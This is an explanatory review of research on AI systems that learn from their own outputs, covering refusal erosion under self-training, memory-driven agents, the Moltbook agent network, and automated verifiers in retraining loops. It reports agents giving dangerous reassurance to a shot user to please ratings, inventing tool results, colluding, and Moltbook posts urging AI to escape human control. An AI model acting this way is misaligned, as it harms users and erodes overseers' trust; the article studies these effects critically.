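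The conversations became less varied in subject and tone, but Anthropic's result doesn't concern the representation of any social group. The models' shared tendency to discuss mysticism also isn't evidence that they became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Later tests suggest that the topic a conversation settles on depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes experiments in which several versions of Claude each had 200 conversations with themselves, each 30 turns long. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). The figure for Opus 4 is lower than the one in its system card partly because it excludes conversations in which consciousness came up but wasn't the main topic. For Opus 4.6 the most common topic was "performativity", at about 46%, and half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly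 about the conversation itself. Changing the model in such a loop may therefore just replace one habitual subject with another.

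## Do a model's ethical standards weaken when it learns from its own outputs?

Models often refuse fewer harmful requests after learning from their own outputs. Researchers have seen this both when training changes a model's weights and when an agent only stores notes about its past work. The self-generated material may not be the cause, since fine-tuning on harmless human data can have the same effect. Few studies have measured any ethical standard other than refusal.

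### Practising on self-made problems

In a method called Absolute Zero, a language model invents coding problems and then solves them. A program runs the code and rewards the model for correct solutions and for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from. The model is retrained using these rewards and then invents the next problems, and no person reviews the problems or solutions.

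Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. In the table, the first three columns of scores show the percentage of responses to harmful requests that an automatic judge rated safe. The last column shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
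| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Scores fell in all 14 comparisons. Some of the drops are weak evidence on their own, such as the 4.5-point drop on HarmBench, which amounts to 18 of 400 requests. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 questions, so chance can't explain the drops of about 6 to 9 points there.

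To track the decline, Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves on the two smaller models for 200 steps (a step is one update to the weights) and repeated HarmBench every ten steps. The smoothed curves show a clear downward trend, so the decline seems to be gradual rather than the result of one bad update.

Some of the models trained with Absolute Zero may have become better at answering harmful questions without losing any standard they once had. Absolute Zero starts from base models, which have not been through the post-training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse. A base model can also score as "safe" because its answer is too muddled to help anyone. The training may have made such answers clearer, since it greatly improved the models' mathematics and most of their coding scores.

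The drop in refusals of malicious code is harder to explain this way, because the judge counted a refusal only if the model clearly declined. The smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 requests before training and only one afterward. Still, it had refused less than a third of the requests to begin with, and its training had consisted of writing code in response to every prompt.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, largely answer the objection. They used Absolute Zero and another self-training method to train three small instruction-tuned models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The models' refusal rates started at 96–99%, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps, and levelled off at about 70–75% by step 500. So self-training can erode refusals that a model had already learned, but the levelling off doesn't support the idea that the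 decay must continue until no refusals are left.

### Why would harmless practice weaken refusals?

Shao and colleagues inspected the problems and solutions one of the coding models produced and found only ordinary coding tasks, with nothing explicitly harmful. The model therefore probably didn't learn bad behavior from harmful examples.

One possible cause is that training rewards correct code but never refusals, so it favours whatever completes the task. Another is that the model may forget how to refuse, because each update changes weights to improve coding, and some of those weights may also support refusals, which are no longer being trained.

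An experiment with the smaller coding model helps to separate these causes. Shao and colleagues collected the correct solutions it had produced during self-training, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, without a reward. The copy scored 52.25% on HarmBench, compared with 63.5% after the reward-based training and 70.5% for the original model. They interpret this as a sign that optimisation pressure matters more than the content of the data. The result also suggests that a model can lose its refusals without reward-based training, which fits forgetting better, since imitating harmless code did more damage.

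Liu and colleagues offer further evidence for forgetting. They identified a set of internal features, less than 2% of the total, that contributed strongly to refusals. Penalising changes to these features during self-training preserved refusals much better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of capability. If the lack of a safety reward were the whole problem, adding one should have worked at least as well.

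Safety training afterward may not fully undo the damage. Shao and colleagues trained one evolved model on 1,000 examples that contrasted safer and less safe answers. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, a gain of only 13 of the 400 requests, and remained below the original 64%. Self-training can also be used to improve safety. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses self-play to teach a model to resist harmful prompts and has it revisit its past failures.

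None of this shows that self-generated data is worse than human data. Shao and colleagues report no control trained on human-written coding problems, so training on those might cause the same decline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely benign data eroded safety training.

The content of the training data does matter, however. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and found that subtly harmful advice increased both compliance with harmful requests and self-interested behavior far more than correct advice did.

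*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a more surprising result from self-distillation, in which the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt plus extra text, such as feedback, while the student receives only the prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's, and the updated student becomes the next teacher.

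The researchers ran this loop on 20 harmful prompts that the models initially refused or answered safely, using a short, harmless remark as the extra text. Compliance with a separate set of 440 harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and from 26% to 94% in a version of Phi-4 of the same size. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following held up, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the problem.

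These figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers reported results from the training stage where the models scored as most harmful. When the extra text included an instruction not to help, compliance fell or stayed about the same. When a simulated user praised the refusals, Qwen3's compliance still rose, but only to between 55% and 64%.

Training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause the problem, so learning from its own outputs is not enough to make a model unsafe. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for harmless prompts likely to shift the models towards compliance, and found some that did. A person who checked each prompt and answer for harmful content could have approved all of this training data. The effect became more severe as models grew from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, so results from tiny models may understate it.

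### When an agent trusts its own notes

A coding agent's refusals of malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, the largest drop Shao and colleagues found in any refusal test, even though the agent had no further training. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model with 480 billion weights, and worked through 50 software problems for three rounds, storing strategies that had succeeded. These notes improved its regular work, raising the share of software problems it solved from 46% to 60%.

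The stored examples may outweigh what the model learned earlier. A long record of completed coding tasks makes completing the next one look like the expected response, even when the task is to write malware. As a remedy, Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it must decide independently. Refusals rose to 66.9%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, with no loss in performance on the software problems. This supports the explanation, but most of the drop in refusals remained.

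The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as the notes. The original prompt only described the agent as a helpful coding assistant, while the later one also encouraged it to use strategies from previous successful tasks. That encouragement alone might have made refusal less likely, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the notes.

In another memory experiment, Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. The same model refused 36.3% of these requests at the start of a different experiment in the paper, so setup alone can shift the rate by ten points, but the 34-point drop is much larger.

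An agent can also learn from its memory to seek good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of actions that had received high or low ratings. In the refund case, the customer had only asked about the exchange policy.

In the medical case, the person at risk is the user, who has been shot and asks for help. According to the record, earlier patients were pleased by reassurance but not by being sent to an emergency room. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services immediately and explained that the old ratings probably came from patients with minor complaints.

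In one run of all 40 cases, the judge marked 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses as unsafe and 14 of GPT-5's. Human judges almost always agreed with it. Without memory, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response. But the researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the cases show how models respond to a misleading record but don't measure how often models would create one.

One simulation suggests that a model's ethical standards can weaken when it learns from a record it built itself. Two copies of Qwen2.5-72B played customer and service agent for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. The agent's behavior stayed stable until round 60, then abruptly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The simulation covered a single scenario with a simulated customer, so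 it provides little evidence of how often such a decline would happen in practice.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that agents without stored examples of refusals became less safe even when they learned only from benign tasks. Storing such examples reduced unsafe behavior but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

### When experience rewards breaking a rule

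In *Alignment Tipping Process*, first released in October 2025, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) study what happens when an agent's experience contradicts its training. They trained models to follow a rule, then fixed the weights and showed them a growing record of their own actions and rewards. They claim that behavior can shift from following the rule to following the rewards.

In one experiment, models could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool for 0.7 units or by reasoning alone for 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth the extra 0.5 units if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or by more than about 42 points on an easy one.

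The models practised on easy problems and then tried hard ones. In a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 trained with rewards for using the tool, tool use on hard problems fell from 57% to 17% over five rounds, and accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. The version without this training declined less, from 55% to 50%, and ended up more accurate. The habit of skipping the tool clearly spread to problems where it did harm, but skipping a tool is a misjudgment about whether it is worth using, and not obviously a moral failing.

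In the second experiment, groups of eight agents chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; if too few did, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. When success required four colluders, untrained agents chose to collude 77% of the time in the reported comparison, compared with 36% for agents given the more effective of two kinds of training against collusion.

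An agent gains on average from colluding only if the chance of success is above 50%. If each of the other seven agents colludes with probability 36% and success requires four colluders, the chance that at least three others join in is about 48%, just below that threshold. If success requires six colluders, the chance that at least five others join in is only about 6%. This rough calculation fits what Han and colleagues observed over three rounds. Collusion spread when success required two or four agents, and declined, often almost to zero, when it required six or eight.

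The same kind of learning can therefore strengthen or weaken a rule, depending on what the environment rewards. The word "collusion" makes the result sound worse than it may be. In the example Han and colleagues describe in detail, the agents chose whether to share information, and nobody outside the group was harmed. The experiment measures whether agents keep to a trained preference, not whether that preference is ethical.

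The effects of training lasted in a third experiment, in which agents were assigned to argue for raising or lowering a value. Over six rounds, untrained agents increasingly abandoned their assigned side, while trained agents rarely did. Agents that learn from rewards can tip, but giving them a memory doesn't always make them do so.

### Did self-evolution cause the failures?

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEABENCH* that earlier work, including that of Shao and colleagues, showed a drop in average safety but did not establish that self-evolution caused it. Agents behave partly at random, so a failure after an update may have nothing to do with the update.

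Their test uses a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant does five ordinary tasks and can respond to feedback by changing its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not its weights. The researchers then stop further changes and give it five new tasks in which a habit from the earlier ones could cause harm. A paired agent that never changed itself attempts the same tasks.

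Across three models and 720 tests, the self-evolving agents completed 47% of tasks, compared with 36% for their partners. They also had 316 safety failures, while their partners had none. One agent built a tool that concealed sensitive details only on request, when it should have concealed them by default. Changes to tools led to failures in 56% of tests, changes to standing instructions in 39%, and changes to memory in 37%.

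The unchanged agents' failure rate was zero because the researchers selected tests that those agents passed, so it doesn't show that they are safe. An automated search then revised each test up to five times to find a version that only the self-evolving agent failed. If both agents failed 30% of the time purely by chance, a single attempt would have a 21% chance of showing this pattern (0.3 × 0.7). Six attempts, the original test and five revisions, would have a 76% chance of showing it at least once.

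Das and colleagues partly guard against this by counting a failure only if a judge can trace it to a stored change. But the judge, Kimi K2.5, was also one of the three language models tested, and it might find a plausible link where none exists.

The results for all the test versions the search tried are more informative. Self-evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and their partners failed 833 (24%). Only the self-evolving agent failed in 514 cases, and only its partner failed in 242. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, though many of the versions are close variants of one another, which weakens the statistical evidence. The search also favoured tasks that would expose failures in self-evolving agents.

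This is better evidence of causation than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the effect in everyday use could be much smaller than eight percentage points. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the cases they selected may not be representative. They also point out that their comparison links the effect to self-evolution as a whole. To trace it to a particular note or tool, researchers would have to compare two agents that differ only in that item.

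### Does refusing less mean judging worse?

A computer-use agent called SEAgent initially refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media, but it agreed after training on tasks chosen to match its growing abilities. Shao and colleagues call the request clearly unethical, but others might see it as a tasteless prank, in which case agreeing to it would show little, if any, ethical decline.

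SEAgent carried out 55% of the unsafe tasks after training, up from 40%, but this increase may partly reflect greater ability rather than weaker standards. It had become much better at using software overall, and its success rate in one code editor, for instance, rose from 13% to 41%. The loss of caution is clearer with phishing websites, which it avoided before training but clicked on afterward.

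Honesty might change separately from refusal. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a broken tool and counted how often they invented a result. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 22 tasks with a memory of earlier plans and 19 without it, and GPT-4.1 in 21 and 18. A difference of three tasks out of 30 could easily be chance.

Few studies follow moral judgements through self-training. The closest is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026). In it, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote competing arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels and compared them in pairs. Training then rewarded the arguments it had judged better. No person chose among the arguments, although the researchers had checked that the model's judgements of argument quality broadly matched people's.

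The model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas became more consistent. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But it correctly identified the moral of a fable 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%, and accepted a user's slanted account of a situation in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. When the researchers presented the two sides of a dispute separately, the model agreed with whoever was speaking in 44% of cases, almost the same as before.

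So a model's verdicts can become firmer without improving, and a refusal test would not detect the difference. However, the declines were small, and the training made only two passes through the dilemmas. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not test whether the changes would grow over many generations. Kaplan mentions a study of moral values across successive releases of 14 models, but it can't isolate the effect of self-training because developers change many things between releases.

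When a model revises its own answers without retraining, its instructions can determine whether it becomes more or less ethical. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), a model's internal representations settled on a non-toxic orientation after repeated revision under moral instructions, and on a toxic one under immoral instructions.

A model's statements about its values are weak evidence of how it will act. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), words for core values persisted through long runs of self-modification. But in a 101-iteration run, a blind judge could not tell GPT-4o's supposed improvements from the versions they replaced at any of the 20 sampled steps.

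A better test would present the same moral cases to every generation and vary details that shouldn't affect the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides a possible design. It asked four models who was at fault in everyday disputes, then changed the wording, the point of view or the narrator's expressions of guilt in 11 ways. Its baseline was each model's most common verdict over three runs, which reduces the risk of mistaking random variation for a change of judgement. The study did not retrain the models, but researchers could repeat the test after each round of self-training.

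They would also need to control how much the model reasons before answering. One of the models that Kaplan fine-tuned on medical advice could reason step by step. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful examples increased. A self-trained model might likewise pass a test in one setting and fail it in the other.

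## Is ethical decay inevitable in a closed system?

Self-training often weakened refusals, but in one set of experiments the decline levelled off while the models still refused at least 70% of harmful requests. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that no society of AI agents can keep evolving in complete isolation from people while remaining safe. They support this with a mathematical argument, an experiment on small language models, and observations from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The mathematical argument shows a limit on what an isolated system can do, but it doesn't prove that safety must decay.

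### From isolation to decay

Wang and colleagues treat safety as a probability distribution. Imagine a list of every text a model could produce. The reference distribution, $\pi^*$, gives each text the probability it would have if the model followed human standards of ethics and accuracy perfectly. Nobody can write this list out, but it provides a fixed point of comparison. Nearly all its probability lies on a set of safe texts. The system's outputs in round $t$ follow their own distribution, $P_t$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this is from the reference:

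$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z)\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It grows when the system rarely produces texts that are common in the reference.

In each round, the agents pool their outputs, draw $N$ of them as a training set and retrain to imitate it. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the state of all the agents after round $t$. The system is isolated if the reference affects the next state only through the current one. Human standards can then shape the starting agents but add nothing later, so the process is a Markov chain:

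$$\pi^* \to \Theta_0 \to \Theta_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \cdots$$

A standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies to every such chain:

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned from the agents' state about which of the possible standards people hold. Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy can't show details of the original that the first copy lacked.

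The argument then turns to rare safe behaviour, such as advising somebody with chest pain to call an ambulance, which a finite training set can miss by chance. Wang and colleagues assume that if a type of behaviour $A$ and everything similar to it are missing from the training set, its expected probability after the round is at most

$$(1-\eta)\,P_t(A) + r_N$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 and $r_N$ is a remainder. If the remainder is small, the behaviour fades and is even more likely to be missing next time. The probability it loses goes to unsafe texts or to other safe ones, and Wang and colleagues argue that the divergence grows in both cases.

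### Gaps in the argument

The data processing inequality shows that information about human standards can't grow in a closed system, but it can stay the same. A system that saves a copy of its starting weights loses none of it. Knowing these standards also doesn't guarantee following them. An agent could know exactly which requests people consider harmful and still grant them all. Another agent might start with good written rules that it follows badly, then become safer by practising them, without learning anything new about what people want.

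The decay therefore depends on the assumption that missing behaviour fades, which Wang and colleagues neither prove nor test. Even if the assumption is true, it applies only to rounds in which the behaviour is missing. Gains in other rounds can balance the losses on average, as they do for rare groups in the simplest retraining loop. Chance also removes rare unsafe behaviour as readily as rare safe behaviour. If 99% of outputs are safe and only chance changes that share, the unsafe outputs have a 99% probability of eventually dying out. A consistent decline in safety requires something that favours unsafe outputs, such as a reward for completing every task.

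The argument is more convincing when the situation is rare. For example, an agent that practises only coding rarely sees harmful requests, so it may get no practice at refusing them. How much its refusals weaken depends on the model and the training.

Wang and colleagues' final result also applies only once parts of the safe set have become so rare that a training set would contain few or no examples of them. They don't prove that every isolated system reaches this stage. They conclude only that isolated self-evolution "typically" leads to degradation, which is a much weaker claim than that degradation is unavoidable.

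The divergence can also grow when nothing unsafe happens. Suppose that, under human standards, half of refusals would include an explanation. One model refuses every harmful request but explains only 10% of its refusals. Another explains half of its refusals but complies with 40% of harmful requests. Both have a divergence of about 0.51. If the first model stopped explaining its refusals, its divergence would become infinite, even though it still refused every harmful request. This loss of variety can make a model less representative, but it isn't necessarily an ethical failure.

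Wang and colleagues also compare safety to physical order, which declines in a closed system under the second law of thermodynamics. This is only an analogy, because the law concerns systems that exchange no energy with their surroundings, and computers draw power whether or not people supervise the agents running on them. Low entropy also does not imply safety, since a model that answers every question with the same insult has zero entropy.

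### Could written rules keep an isolated system safe?

One remedy Wang and colleagues suggest is an "external verifier" that applies hard-coded rules to the agents' outputs. But if people write the rules and store them in the system before the loop starts, no new information about human standards enters later, so the system is still isolated by the paper's definition. The mathematical model even lets agents filter their own outputs before training on them. Wang and colleagues also suggest comparing the agents with the starting model every few rounds and resetting them if they have drifted too far. This can also be done inside an isolated system, using a saved copy of the starting model.

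Copying can still introduce errors into a stored rule. Suppose a rule answers one yes-or-no question, and each round has a 10% chance of flipping the answer. The system could instead keep nine copies, each with an independent 10% chance of flipping, and reset them all to the majority answer after every round.

| Rounds | Chance that a single copy is wrong | Chance that the majority of nine is wrong |
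|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 49% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 50% | 8.2% |

More copies would lower the risk further. Ordinary computer files are also far more reliable than this example, so a system could preserve its written rules for a very long time.

The refusal experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that a fixed internal reference can preserve behaviour as well as text. They penalised changes to refusal-related features relative to the starting model, which kept refusal rates above 95% for 500 steps of self-training. Further tests, on a 9-billion-weight model and over as many as 5,000 steps, gave similar results. This is good evidence against rapid, unavoidable decay, although it covers single models and only one ethical standard. One model also refused up to 18% of harmless requests at the penalty strength the researchers chose.

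Rules do little good if the agents stop applying them properly. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a self-modifying system might pass familiar tests while its internal concepts change, leaving its written principles unable to guide it in new cases. A frozen copy of the starting model could judge the agents' behaviour, but it would never learn to recognise new kinds of harm. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats it as an open question which safety properties can survive a long series of different updates.

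Competition could also weaken rules if agents can change them. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models a population of agents whose written constitutions mutate. In this model, simple altruism soon disappears as agents that devote fewer resources to humans take over. The paper looks for constitutions that would prevent this, so it doesn't treat the outcome as inevitable.

An isolated system can preserve the information about human standards it started with, but it can't gain more. If it loses some of that information and no copy remains, it can recover it only by chance. If people's standards change, or a situation arises that the original rules don't settle, the system has no way to get information about what people want. Isolation therefore rules out any guarantee that the system will keep up with human standards, but it doesn't force the system to abandon the ones it already has.

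### Twenty rounds of self-evolution

Wang and colleagues also ran two self-evolving systems for 20 rounds, using agents based on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. In one system, a questioner invented problems, a solver answered them, and reinforcement learning updated both. In the other, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries of their conversations in memory.

The researchers tested the agents on 50 harmful requests, using an automated method that searches for wording likely to overcome a model's refusals. They scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and the attacks succeeded more often. The success rate also rose in the memory system, but more slowly. The researchers measured truthfulness with 817 questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods. Truthfulness fell in both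 systems, and more steeply in the one with memory.

The starting score of 3.6 shows that the agents were already giving quite harmful answers under attack, so the experiment tracked the decline of a weak defence and didn't test whether a safe society would become unsafe. The sample of 50 requests is also small. If scores for individual requests had a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of 0.3, which isn't much smaller than the rise of 0.5. The trend over 20 rounds is better evidence of a decline than the two endpoints.

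It is less clear that isolation caused the decline. To show this, the researchers would need to compare the system with an otherwise identical one that received human corrections, which they don't report doing. They also report no control trained for as long on human-written problems, and none with a memory full of human-written notes. These controls matter because Shao and colleagues found that imitating correct code made a model less safe than self-play did.

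The two systems may not have been isolated. The first follows the method in *Dr. Zero* (Yue and colleagues, 2026), in which both models consult an outside search engine. The second follows the method in *EvolveR* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which agents search an outside knowledge base and earn rewards for matching known correct answers. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they removed these sources. If they kept them, truthfulness fell even though outside facts still reached the agents.

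The reward in Dr. Zero may be a simpler explanation. The solver earns it by matching the questioner's answer, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that some of those answers may be wrong. Training on wrong answers could make a model less truthful, and the reward does not encourage refusals. Neither system closely matches the mathematical argument, which is about agents that retrain by imitating their pooled outputs.

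Self-evolution can also make models safer, depending on what the training rewards. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that six sizes of Qwen3, including the 8-billion-parameter version, became safer with a method that trains models on their own failures. The main comparison covers only two rounds, so it provides little evidence about the long run, but it shows that self-evolution need not weaken safety from the start.

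### Was Moltbook a closed system?

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on the site.

Wang and colleagues call Moltbook a "representative closed multi-agent ecosystem" and see several of its discussions as confirmation of their theory. In one, agents joined an invented lobster religion called Crustafarianism. In another, they applauded "Wake the Machine", a post by the account WinWard that urged AI to break free of human control. Other agents added details to a plan to destroy human civilisation. These examples show that such exchanges occurred, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how common they were or whether they became more common.

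People influenced Moltbook throughout. They write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and they can also post through an agent's account, as 10a Labs (2026) explains in *When Agents Talk*. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and found that 18.28% were harmful. Most of these were manipulative or toxic, while 1.48% of all posts were explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords. There is no earlier baseline, so these figures can't show whether the agents' behaviour got worse.

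In an analysis of posting times from February 2026, researchers tried to separate the agents' own activity from human prompting. Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw software, which has them check the site on a schedule, at least four hours apart. An agent left alone should post fairly regularly, whereas a person might prompt several posts in an evening and then none for a day. The researchers measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.16. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 12 and 7.6 hours have the same average but give about 1.2. The researchers classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

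Among accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. The researchers traced six themes that had attracted wide attention to their earliest posts, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. Crustafarianism and the claims of machine consciousness began with irregular accounts, and the first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the middle range. Such posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after a security breach closed the site and people had to reconnect their agents.

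WinWard, which wrote "Wake the Machine", was one of four accounts that together wrote about a third of the comments collected up to 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a coordinated bot operation. The account is therefore a poor guide to how independent agents behave.

The timing method can misclassify accounts. OpenClaw agents can reply at once when another user mentions them, which makes their timing irregular without human prompting, and the researchers had no accounts of known origin to test the method on. They treat the shutdown as confirmation of the method, because 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterward were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But they attribute a later rise in regular accounts to scheduled agents returning before their operators did, which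 contradicts their explanation of the first six hours. The percentages are therefore rough, although timing isn't the only evidence that people were heavily involved.

Wang and colleagues are most concerned that other agents joined in, which human prompting of the first post doesn't explain. But replies seem to have played a small part, since about 91% of the material on the six themes was new posts. The discussions also didn't retrain the underlying models, so the mathematical argument doesn't apply here. If agents on Moltbook did abandon their standards, they did so while people were configuring them, prompting them and posting in their name, and some of that input encouraged the behaviour.

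## Can automated checks replace human review?

Automated checks can inspect far more outputs than people could, and they can keep a retraining loop from collapsing by adding information that the model lacks. Most of that information, such as the photographs a filter learned from or the rules an automated judge applies, originally came from people, so the checks miss anything those people left out.

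### Filters and verifiers

A verifier accepts or rejects each output before the next model trains on it. It may be a program that runs code, a metric that compares a summary with a human-written one, or a model trained to recognise real pictures.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, tested an image verifier on handwritten digits. They trained a small generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it on its own outputs for 40 rounds. The verifier, trained on 60,000 real images, kept the 10% of each digit's images that looked most real. The digits degraded badly without the verifier, but with it the generator's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, improved to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. So the verifier passed on much of what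 it had learned from images the generator never saw. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or reversed.

Yi and colleagues also prove, for linear regression, that such a loop moves towards whatever the verifier believes. If $\theta_k$ is the model after $k$ rounds and $\theta_c$ is the centre of the verifier's beliefs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{noise}$$

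where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The truth doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose 85% of nurses are women, a model starts at 79%, and the verifier's belief is centred on 88%. If each round closes 30% of the gap to 88%, the model reaches 84.9% after three rounds, then overshoots and settles at 88%. A developer who stopped measuring after three rounds would think the verifier was almost perfect.

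Verifiers can also favour the kinds of output the generator already produces well. Yi and colleagues selected pictures separately for each digit because the easiest digits would otherwise have crowded out the rest. This worked because they knew which categories to protect, but the verifier still rejected a disproportionate number of the harder-to-draw variants.

In one language experiment, researchers retrained a 135-million-parameter model for 15 rounds on the 12.5% of its news summaries that best matched human-written ones. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while a model retrained on unfiltered summaries did not meaningfully improve. Nobody had to read the outputs, but the filter relied on human-written summaries in every round.

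### Filters that know only part of the data

A hospital that uses its own records to filter synthetic ones may reject realistic records because they describe kinds of patients it rarely treats. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that this kind of filter can cause the loss of diversity it was meant to prevent.

Their mathematical model is a loop that keeps all its old data, which normally makes such a loop stable. Each round fits a bell curve to the accumulated data, generates candidates and adds only those closest to a target. They prove that the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero at least as fast as $t^{-\psi}$ after $t$ rounds, where $\psi$ is a positive number that depends on the filter. At that rate, if $\psi$ is 0.5, ten times as many rounds leave about a third of the variance. Larger batches don't prevent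 this, because the loss comes mainly from the filter rather than from chance.

The researchers also simulated data made up of groups of unequal size, with 500 examples per round. The table shows the results after 200 rounds.

| Loop | Spread remaining | Share of smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps old data, no filter | 100% | 24.3% |
| Keeps old data, narrow filter | 7% | 15.9% |
| Replaces old data, no filter | 56% | 20.5% |
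| Replaces old data, narrow filter | 0% | 1.2% |

In the second row, the smallest group still makes up 16% of the data even though 93% of the spread is gone. A check that counted groups would miss most of that loss.

In an image test, Qiao and colleagues divided real pictures unevenly among ten parties. In each round, a generator made 200,000 candidates and a filter added 50,000 of them to a growing pool, from which the researchers drew the next training set. The table gives FID after ten rounds (lower is better), then recall, which measures diversity (higher is better).

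| Selection method | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | STL-10 (varied objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 / 0.48 | 95 / 0.53 | 96 / 0.28 |
| Closest to the local average | 116 / 0.35 | 111 / 0.58 | 87 / 0.46 |
| Matching local variation | 115 / 0.47 | 131 / 0.55 | 92 / 0.51 |
| One reference averaged across parties | 85 / 0.57 | 69 / 0.63 | 75 / 0.62 |
| A separate reference for each party | 71 / 0.58 | 65 / 0.71 | 69 / 0.71 |

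On the first two collections, filtering with a skewed local reference gave a worse FID than choosing at random. On faces it gave a better FID, perhaps because all faces share a basic structure. Recall on STL-10 was slightly higher with the local filters than with random choice, so the poor FID there doesn't show that variety was lost. The filters also helped when every party had a similar mix of pictures. A narrow filter can therefore cause collapse, but doesn't always.

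The same problem appeared in text. When a filter for Llama-2-7B's news summaries used only technology stories as its reference, the model retrained on the filtered summaries did worse on other topics than one trained on randomly selected summaries.

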